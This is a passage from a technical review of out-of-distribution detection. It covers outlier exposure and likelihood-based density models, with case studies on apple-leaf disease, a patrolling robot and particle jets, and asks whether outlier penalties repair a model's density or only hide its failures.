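For a kind of outlier that never occurs in the auxiliary set, no finite $C$ exists, so the bound gives no guarantee. Adding more examples of the kinds already in the set would only improve the estimate of $q(A)$.

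Any guarantee for truly new outliers needs an assumption about how the network generalises. Wu and colleagues' theorem, for example, assumes that the outlier lies close to an altered copy of a normal image in the network's feature space. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* argues on theoretical grounds that training on more diverse auxiliary outliers helps the detector generalise. Such results can explain why a broad set of auxiliary outliers is sensible, but users cannot check the assumptions for outliers that have not appeared yet.

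### Diseased leaves

Tests outside the standard benchmarks show how the method works when the normal data come from a particular application. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained classifiers to recognise diseases of apple leaves from 15,675 photographs in five classes. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because classifiers trained on ImageNet confidently misjudge them. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. The AUROC values, in per cent, were:

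| Method | Auxiliary outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | no | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy | no | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Uniform predictions on outliers | yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra outlier class | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

A small auxiliary set was enough to turn a detector that was no better than chance on cars and flowers into a good one. Energy fine-tuning slightly lowered the average accuracy over the five classes, from 93.4% to 92.3%. The penalty also changed the network's internal features, not just the calibration of the energy. A score based on the distance to the five nearest training images reached 81% on flowers before energy fine-tuning and 98% afterwards.

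The extra class looks like a fair competitor to energy fine-tuning and uniform predictions, and it easily beat both. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers, and calls energy fine-tuning the best practical method. But the other two methods used the same 1,600 images and also relied on knowing that they were outliers. None of the three methods saw cars, textures or flowers from the test sets during this training. The extra class did have a different training procedure, starting again from the pretrained ImageNet network instead of the finished leaf classifier.

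Shah also tried WOODS, a method that accepts an unlabelled mixture of normal data and outliers. When leaves made up about half of the mixture, it reached 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers. This is better than training without outliers but well below the methods that used labelled outliers. The contrastive flow of Schmier and colleagues tolerated a much higher share of normal data, though on a different task.

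Cars were about as difficult as flowers for most methods, although a person would find cars far less like leaves. The three test sets omit the hardest realistic case, in which an orchard camera photographs leaves of another crop or an unknown disease of apple trees. A near-perfect score on flowers may mean only that the network has learned what this particular set of leaf photographs looks like. All of these results concern classifiers.

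### A robot in a corridor

For density models, the most informative field test is *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022), a study of a patrolling robot. The researchers collected 132,838 camera frames from office and university corridors. The normal frames show tidy, empty corridors. The others contain 16 types of anomaly, including puddles, open doors, people, small screws on the floor and a misaligned camera.

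An autoencoder trained only on normal frames compresses each frame to 128 numbers, and a RealNVP flow models their density. To this flow they added the margin loss that Hendrycks and colleagues had used for PixelCNN++, with a margin of 100. Unlike the MoCo features of the contrastive flows, these features come from a network that has seen neither the anomalies nor a large collection of other images. The AUROC values, in per cent, were:

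| Method | Trained on anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | no | 67 |
| RealNVP | no | 73 |
| Two-class classifier on the same features | yes | 73 |
| Classifier of locations, uniform predictions on outliers | yes | 55 |
| RealNVP with margin loss | yes | 80 |

The location classifier learned to identify which of three environments a frame came from, and its uncertainty served as the outlier score. This failed, probably because a puddle or a screw does not make the environment harder to recognise. Unlike a density model, a detector that uses a classifier's uncertainty works only if anomalies make the classifier's task harder.

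The flow also improved with only a few anomalous examples. Its AUROC rose from 73% to 75% with 64 anomalous frames and levelled off after about 1,000. The two-class classifier did worse than the plain flow when trained with fewer than 64 anomalous frames. Classifiers did well with 64 random images in the ImageNet benchmark, but the outliers there were different objects, whereas a few screws change only a tiny part of a corridor.

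However, the training set included the same kinds of anomalies as the test set, so the increase from 73% to 80% does not measure transfer. To test transfer, Mantegazza and colleagues exposed the flow to 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 randomly chosen types of anomaly, repeated each experiment 30 times, and measured detection of exposed and unexposed types separately. Most of the improvement was on the exposed types. Detection of the unexposed types did not get worse, but it improved only a little, and only when the flow had trained on more than six types.

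This result is less hopeful than those on standard image benchmarks. The auxiliary outliers were realistic and came from the same corridors, yet training on puddles did little to help the model detect open doors. The validation set contains no anomalies, so it could not be used to choose the margin or weight that detects them best. If the test set guided that choice, the gains are somewhat overstated.

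### Particle jets

A particle physics study shows unusually clearly which new kinds of outliers the penalty helps detect. In *Variational Autoencoders for Anomalous Jet Tagging*, Cheng, Arguin and colleagues (2020) looked for unusual jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Their normal data were 600,000 simulated jets from ordinary quarks and gluons. Their model, a variational autoencoder, compresses a jet into a few random variables and reconstructs it. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the model is closely related to the density models discussed so far, although it does not compute an exact density.

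The plain model mostly recognised anomalies by their mass. Physicists often want a score that does not depend on mass, because they search for new particles by looking for a bump in the mass distribution. When Cheng and colleagues forced the score to be independent of mass, the likelihood failure appeared, with the model rating several kinds of anomaly as more normal than the normal jets.

They then added 120,000 jets from W bosons as auxiliary outliers. They simulated W bosons with many masses and selected the jets so that their mass distribution matched that of the normal jets. The model therefore had to separate the two sets by differences other than mass. One version of the penalty is a margin loss on how far a jet's compressed representation departs from a standard Gaussian.

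The next table shows this version's AUROC in per cent. "Prongs" is the number of separate cores in a jet. The mass is 174 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) in every row except the first.

| Test jets | Plain model | Independent of mass, no outliers | With W jets as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, 80 GeV, two prongs | 68.4 | 40.7 | 91.3 |
| W, two prongs | 86.6 | 40.0 | 83.2 |
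| Higgs, nearly two prongs | 79.1 | 34.1 | 73.9 |
| Top quark, three prongs | 87.3 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| Higgs, four prongs | 81.8 | 61.9 | 62.5 |

The model trained with outlier exposure was much better than the plain model at detecting light W jets, the kind it had trained on, but its detection scores were lower for every heavy jet in the table. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the loss of mass information, which had made heavy jets easy to find. The middle column is therefore a fairer baseline, because that model also had to ignore mass but was trained without outliers.

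In that comparison, the penalty helped in every row. The gain was 43 points for the heavy W jets. Among jets from other particles, it was 40 points for the Higgs jets that look almost two-pronged, 9 for the three-pronged top jets and less than 1 for the four-pronged Higgs jets. The gain was thus larger for jets that more closely resembled the auxiliary outliers, even when they came from a different particle.

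## Does the penalty repair the likelihood or hide its failure?

Researchers disagree about why plain training fails, and what an outlier penalty achieves depends on which explanation is right. One explanation is estimation error. On this view, house numbers have practically no density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, but the model assigns them too much because its architecture favours images whose neighbouring pixels are easy to predict. The other explanation is that smooth images may really have high density but occupy so small a region that they almost never occur among normal data. High density would then be a poor guide to what an image shows.

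A penalty could correct a density that is wrong, but it would deliberately distort one that is right, producing a useful score but a worse density. Detection results alone cannot show which has happened, because a worse density model can be a better detector. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) demonstrated this by treating a Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 samples from it. The smaller model fitted less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true distribution.

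### Moving density without changing the loss

The estimation-error account rests on the fact that maximum likelihood rewards density only at the training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Take any density $p$ with a finite upper bound and draw a tiny ball around every training image. As the balls shrink, the probability inside them goes to zero, so at some radius they hold at most half of the total. Leave $p$ unchanged inside the balls, remove all the probability outside them, and pack it into small balls around any outliers you like. If $P(S)$ is the probability around the training images and the new balls have a total volume of $1/(2c)$, the density at the outliers is

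$$2c\,\bigl(1 - P(S)\bigr) \ge c$$

The number $c$ can be arbitrarily large. The new density has exactly the same training loss as the old one but assigns high likelihood to the chosen outliers.

Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models of celebrity faces. One gives high density to all faces, including slightly noisy or brightened copies, much as a person would. The other gives high density to all smooth, structured images, including house numbers, but not to noisy faces. If the two regions have the same volume and both contain the training images, both models have the same loss. The architecture and training procedure determine which model the optimiser finds.

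The rearranged density in the proof is more extreme than that of real models. It is zero between the balls, so nearly every new face would have zero density, and the problem would be obvious on a held-out test set. Trained flows, however, give similar likelihoods to training and test images. Zhang and colleagues address this mismatch with an example in which the held-out likelihood hardly changes. If the normal data are spread evenly over a million possible images, a perfect model gives each one a probability of one in a million. If 1% of the probability then moves to 10,000 possible outliers, each outlier has a probability of one in a million and each normal image has slightly less. The model now ranks outliers above normal images, but the negative log-likelihood of normal data has risen only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 (in natural logarithms). With 100 possible outliers, a shift of 0.01% is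 enough to make the ranking wrong.

The same arithmetic helps explain how a model can generate convincing photographs and almost never a house number, yet assign higher likelihood to house numbers. Glow's log-likelihood is about 3,300 bits per image higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. But probability is density times volume, and in 3,072 dimensions a region slightly less than half as wide in every direction has a volume smaller by a factor of about $2^{3300}$, which is enough to offset the higher density.

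Moving the misplaced probability away from outliers should have very little effect on the likelihood term. But that term is just as insensitive to where the penalty moves the probability.

### The case that the density is right

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from a standard Gaussian in many dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell far from it. With 3,072 dimensions, the shell has a radius of about 55, and the log density is about 2,200 bits higher at the origin than at a typical sample. A perfect model would therefore give the highest density to an input of all zeros, even though that input would be a very strange sample. The shell is a typical set, a region that holds nearly all the probability without containing the points of highest density.

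To test whether deep models cause the failure, Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Its likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 2%, even worse than a PixelCNN++ at 16%. They conclude that the failure does not necessarily mean that a deep model has learned its density badly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, also attribute the failure to the data, specifically to the low entropy of the outliers.

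The Gaussian experiment is weaker support than it looks, because a Gaussian is a crude model of photographs and the density it gives to images of house numbers may itself be an estimation error. The experiment does establish that correlations between pixels are enough to cause the failure, even without coupling layers or convolutions.

Zhang and colleagues find the true-density account implausible for these datasets. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples. If a house number would never appear, its true density is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. They acknowledge that this assumption is untestable. If it holds, it also weakens the objection that densities depend on coordinates, since changing coordinates cannot make a zero density positive.

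They also object to using the typical set as the definition of normal. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, but that sequence is not in the typical set, whose members contain about 75% heads. Replacing one of those members with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds a similar example, in which the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian looks very unusual by its distance from the centre but ordinary by the average of its coordinates.

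Estimation error seems the better explanation of why images of house numbers receive higher likelihoods than images of animals and vehicles. Evidence from a newer kind of model also supports it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet fails badly at detecting pictures of textures, and that it often reconstructs noisy versions of them accurately although it never trained on them. As with flows, what the model learned about local structure carries over to images outside the training distribution.

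### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Detection depends on the ratio of outlier density to normal density, which a model of the normal data alone does not provide, even without estimation error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* derives this ratio from Bayes' rule, and a two-class classifier learns it. Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and the outliers one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and we model the normal data with a Gaussian centred at $\mu$. The true value, $\mu = 0$, gives the best likelihood and an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving $\mu$ towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, the best any score can achieve here, because the model then ranks inputs purely by how far to the right they lie.

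The same conflict appears with real features. The paper fits a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaces the fitted covariance with a trivial one. The likelihood of normal data gets worse at every step, while detection of images from new classes improves.

Likelihood fails partly because a density records distinctions that a user may not care about. If the normal data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but a thousand breeds of dog and only ten of cat, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as a hundred times less probable than a typical cat. A user looking for pictures that show neither animal would prefer a model that ignores breeds.

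By this argument, the penalty makes the score more suitable for detecting outliers by turning density into something closer to a ratio. But the ratio is defined using the auxiliary outliers, and the test outliers may differ from them. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier learned to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for the third class. It then correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

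### Flows trained on pairs of datasets

Kirichenko and colleagues tested directly whether a flow can tell image datasets apart by likelihood. They trained RealNVP to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \log p(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{\substack{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}} \\ \log p(x) > c}} \log p(x)$$

The second sum covers only the $N_{\text{out}}$ outliers whose log-likelihood is still above the threshold $c$. For colour images, $c$ was $-100{,}000$, or about −33 per dimension, which is far below the usual log-likelihood of natural images. For grey images, it was −30,000. The experiments paired CIFAR-10 with celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and Fashion-MNIST with handwritten digits, and used each dataset in a pair in turn as the normal data.

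The two log-likelihood histograms separated clearly in all six cases. Kirichenko and colleagues give no AUROC for these runs, but the contrast with plain training is large. Their ordinary RealNVP had an AUROC of 6.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 10.8% for clothing against digits.

The experiment shows that flows can represent a density that ranks these datasets correctly, so their failure under plain training is not due to limited capacity. Zhang and colleagues found the same for PixelCNN++, with clothing as normal data and digits as outliers. Over five runs, the AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. They infer that the model class contains solutions that are about as good as the usual one and don't fail on these outliers, but that maximum likelihood does not find them.

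Kirichenko and colleagues also plotted each flow's likelihoods for a third dataset. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from faces gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Plain training had also barely separated faces from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 56.0%, so training the flow to reject SVHN's house numbers seems not to have helped it detect faces.

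The result for SVHN is harder to interpret. Under plain training, house numbers ranked well above the photographs in likelihood, so a likelihood similar to that of the photographs might be a modest improvement. The similarity might also be an effect of the plot's scale, since a gap of two or three thousand is hard to see on an axis that extends to −100,000. In either case, the flow could not detect the house numbers by likelihood.

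### Signs of repair and signs of concealment

Results are better with a broad auxiliary set. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned PixelCNN++ with Tiny Images as the auxiliary set, it became much better at detecting house numbers, which it had never trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues note the contrast with their own third-dataset results. The two experiments differ in both architecture and outliers, but the breadth of the outliers is the likelier reason for the contrast, because the contrastive flow trained with only horses as outliers also failed to improve on other classes.

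Results with the two-model loss of Schirrmeister and colleagues also support repair. After training with this loss, Glow no longer gave its highest scores to single-colour web images, and its raw likelihood was much better at detecting CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 photographs look much like CIFAR-10's but show other objects, so smoothness alone could hardly separate them. The likelihood must now depend on something closer to content, at least for images like those in the web collection that supplied both CIFAR-100 and the auxiliary outliers.

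The worry is what happens to other images. The penalised log-likelihood can be written as the old one minus a learned correction:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(x) = \log p_{\text{old}}(x) - g(x)$$

Where the correction is smaller than the original gap in likelihood, the old ranking remains. In the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, house numbers scored about 3,300 bits higher than CIFAR-10 photographs, and constant images about 8,800 bits higher. Suppose training lowers both scores by 5,000 bits and leaves the photographs' scores unchanged. House numbers would then score about 1,700 bits below the photographs, but constant images would still score about 3,800 bits above them. The correction would look completely successful on a benchmark that includes house numbers but no constant images.

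The uneven results are what one would expect if the correction depended on how closely an input resembles the auxiliary outliers. The fine-tuned PixelCNN++ remained weak on Rademacher noise, which looks nothing like the web pictures used as auxiliary outliers, and the margin loss even made the last scale of Glow worse at detecting house numbers. These results do not prove that the old ranking persists beneath the correction.

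No penalty can remove every blind spot. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score there are outliers whose scores have the same distribution as those of normal data. For example, if the normal data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, one can slide every point around the origin onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The points now form a line, but each has the same density under the Gaussian, so the AUROC is 50%. A penalised likelihood is still a single number per image, so training can only move such blind spots to places that matter less.

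The penalty may also make a model worse on normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* finds that outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier better at detecting most new kinds of image, though not handwritten digits. But the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in pictures that were blurred, noisy or from other collections. A density model might similarly start to reject normal objects photographed with a different camera.

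### Remedies that need no outliers

If plain models already contain the information needed for detection, a better way to extract it might make the penalty unnecessary. *Shaken, and Stirred* offers evidence that they contain it. Removing the innermost layers of a PixelCNN++, which handle relations across the whole image, left the likelihood of house numbers almost unchanged but noticeably reduced that of CIFAR-10 images. The model had learned some large-scale structure specific to its training data, but local patterns had more influence on the likelihood.

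The remedy compares an image with altered copies of itself. A PixelCNN++ trained on faces gives an upside-down face a lower likelihood than an upright one, because the features no longer come in the expected order. For traffic signs, which are unfamiliar either way up, the two likelihoods are nearly the same. The score is therefore

$$\sum_{x'} \bigl[\log p(x) - \log p(x')\bigr]$$

where low values indicate outliers. In the version called stirring, the copies $x'$ are seven rotations and reflections of $x$. In shaking, they are nine rearrangements of its halves or quarters. Neighbouring pixels mostly stay together, so their contribution largely cancels. One extra rule flags any image whose plain likelihood is far below that of the training data. Without it, stirring scored as low as 55% on noise in the tests with grey images.

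On natural images, stirring raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++ by about 57% on average and shaking raised it by about 47%. The gains for Glow were smaller, 17% with stirring and 38% with shaking, and on medical images they averaged only about 4%. Stirring had its lowest AUROC, about 82%, when a model of handwritten letters was tested on digits, which is understandable because some letters and digits look alike, such as O and zero.

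Osada and colleagues keep image complexity as a separate variable. For each normal image, they record its compressed size and the log density of its transformed point $z$ under the flow's Gaussian, leaving out the volume term. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs. CIFAR-10 differs from celebrity faces mainly in latent density and from house numbers mainly in complexity, so the two values together separate it from both. A variant based on ResFlow, another type of flow, reached 93.5% on house numbers and 99.9% on faces. It did worse with house numbers as the normal data, falling below 60% on pictures of towers.

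The white-noise test of Wang and colleagues checks whether a model's errors are correlated, where each error is the difference between a pixel and the model's prediction of it from earlier pixels. The errors should be uncorrelated for normal images, but they are correlated for unfamiliar ones. The score is the sum of the squared correlations between errors at different vertical distances.

The next table compares these methods with outlier losses, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, SVHN as test outliers and AUROC in per cent:

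| Remedy | Model | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | PixelCNN++ | Tiny Images | 75.8 |
| Two-model loss, raw likelihood | Glow | Tiny Images | 95.5 |
| Stirring | PixelCNN++ | none | 94 |
| Complexity and latent density | Glow | none | 91.5 |
| White-noise test | PixelCNN++ | none | 83 |
| White-noise test | multivariate Gaussian | none | 95 |
| Likelihood of pretrained features | RealNVP | none | 73.3 |

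Kirichenko and colleagues took the features in the last row from a network trained on ImageNet, so their method indirectly uses other images. They also changed the flow by adding a narrow bottleneck to the networks inside its coupling layers, so that these networks could no longer copy neighbouring pixels. With this change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits, but one trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

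For this pair of datasets, auxiliary outliers bring almost no advantage over the best methods without them. The Gaussian reaches 95% using only the errors of a linear predictor to recognise house numbers, so a high score on SVHN is no evidence that a model responds to content, as Wang and colleagues point out. CIFAR-100 is a better test of that, and the two-model loss has a result on it that these remedies do not match. *Shaken, and Stirred* does not include CIFAR-100, and Osada and colleagues leave the detection of new kinds of object to future work.

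### Tests that could tell repair from concealment

The most direct test would measure likelihood against image complexity before and after training with outliers. Osada and colleagues have already made suitable images. They smoothed some CIFAR-10 photographs by averaging over increasingly large blocks, added increasingly strong noise to others, and averaged pure noise over blocks of 1 to 32 pixels. In both flows and PixelCNN++ trained without outliers, likelihood rose as these images became simpler. Once smoothing has made the object in a photograph unrecognisable, likelihood should fall if the penalty repairs the density, but keep rising if it hides the failure. Nobody appears to have run this test on a penalised density model.

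Compressed size is an imperfect measure of complexity, so the test should not depend on it alone. *Shaken, and Stirred* found that images of a single colour all compress to about the same size, but their log-likelihoods under a PixelCNN++ range from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. A test with constant images therefore needs many colours. These images are easy to make and would be especially informative because plain models rate some of them so highly. The nearest existing evidence is the list of top-scoring web images from Schirrmeister and colleagues, but those images came from the same collection as the auxiliary outliers, so they do not show how images from outside it would score.

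Held-out likelihood of normal data is the only test with a clear published result. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of 12 units on clothing, or about 0.02 bits per pixel. Removing misplaced probability should, if anything, raise the likelihood of normal data slightly, so even this small drop suggests that learning to reject digits worsened the model's fit to clothing. The outliers in that experiment came from a single, easily recognised dataset. A broad web collection overlaps much more with the normal data and could lower its likelihood further. A large drop would show that the model no longer estimates the density of normal data, but a small one doesn't rule out failure on other outliers, as the example with a million images demonstrates.

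Samples from the model could show whether the probability taken from the auxiliary outliers has moved to images that resemble neither the training data nor those outliers. Attempts to sample from contrastive flows on pixels have failed, but this does not settle the question because the failures may reflect numerical instability more than a bad density. Good samples would not prove that the penalty repaired the likelihood either, since a constant image can have a very high density and still almost never be sampled.

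Two experiments designed for plain models would be easy to repeat. In the first, Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped Fourier amplitudes and phases and found that the likelihood of an ordinary Glow followed the amplitudes, whereas after a successful repair it should follow the phases. The second is stirring, which needs no outliers. If the penalty has made the likelihood depend more on large-scale structure, turning a normal photograph upside down should lower its likelihood by more than it did before.
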